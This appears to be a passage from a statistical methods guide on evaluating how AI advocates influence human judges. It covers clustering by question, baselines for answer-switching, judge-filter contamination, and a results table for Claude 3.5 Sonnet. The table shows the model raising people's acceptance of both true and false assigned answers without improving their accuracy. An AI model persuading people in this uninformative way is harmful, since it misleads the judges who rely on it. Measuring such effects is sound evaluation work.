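Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had many questions about each passage. Comparing the standard error with and without grouping the verdicts by question is a quick way to spot the problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles such grouping.

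Rerunning the judge on the same questions soon stops helping. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and unlimited runs reduce it by at most two-thirds. Chen and colleagues ran every condition three times, but their two Claude models changed their decision in only about 1% of cases, so the extra runs added almost no information about those judges. They grouped the verdicts by task and also repeated the analysis, leaving out a different task each time, to check that no single task was responsible for the result.

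Analyses of experiments with people need to account for the same judges and the same questions appearing more than once in the data. Resampling both judges and questions gives a confidence interval that applies to new people answering new questions.

### Questions chosen because judges were unsure

Experimenters sometimes pick questions the judge is unsure about, as in the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Unsure people often change their answers when someone merely asks them again, which can look like persuasion.

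In an extreme invented case, a judge guesses every answer and the advocate always argues for the option the judge did not choose. The baseline acceptance of the assigned answer, taken from the judge's first answers, is therefore zero. If the judge then ignores the advocate and guesses again, acceptance rises to 50% for true and false answers alike. S is then 50 points, D is zero and U is 1, although the advocate had no influence.

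If judges who are asked twice without an advocate often switch their answers, the experiment has this problem. Experimenters can correct for it by using those second answers, on the same selected questions, as the baseline. A large S on such questions is also weak evidence about questions on which people are confident, so the report should state how the experimenters selected the questions.

Cai and colleagues removed questions that GPT-5.4 answered wrongly when it reasoned at length, then used GPT-5.4 without reasoning as one of their 14 judges. The remaining questions may suit that judge better than the others, so a comparison between judges would be safer if the filtering model were not one of the judges.

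### A completed report

The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the quiz. The intervals cover sampling error between people but not the choice of questions, and they treat T and A as independent. The values of d' and c come from group averages and assume that the two curves are equally wide.

| Entry | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted with the advocate (H) | 82.4% | 80.3 to 84.5 |
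| False answers accepted with the advocate (F) | 44.9% | 41.6 to 48.2 |
| True answers accepted alone (H₀) | 70.2% | 67.6 to 72.8 |
| False answers accepted alone (F₀) | 29.8% | 27.2 to 32.4 |
| Agreement shift (S) | +13.65 points | 11.7 to 15.6 |
| Truth-tracking gain (D) | −1.45 points | −4.7 to +1.8 |
| Uninformative share (U), from percentage points | 0.90 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| Discriminability (d'), alone and with the advocate | 1.06 and 1.06 | Change: −0.19 to +0.19 |
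| Criterion (c), alone and with the advocate | 0 and −0.40 | Change: −0.46 to −0.34 |
| Uninformative share (U), from d' and c | 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Assumed share of true assignments (π) | 0.50, by random assignment | – |
| π above which listening pays | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Judges | 354 with Claude, 180 alone | – |
| Questions | 54 in total, 10 per judge | – |
| Selection of questions | None based on judges' confidence; D is +2.2 without the 12 easiest | – |
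| Controls | A separate group working alone, and human persuaders; no control messages | – |
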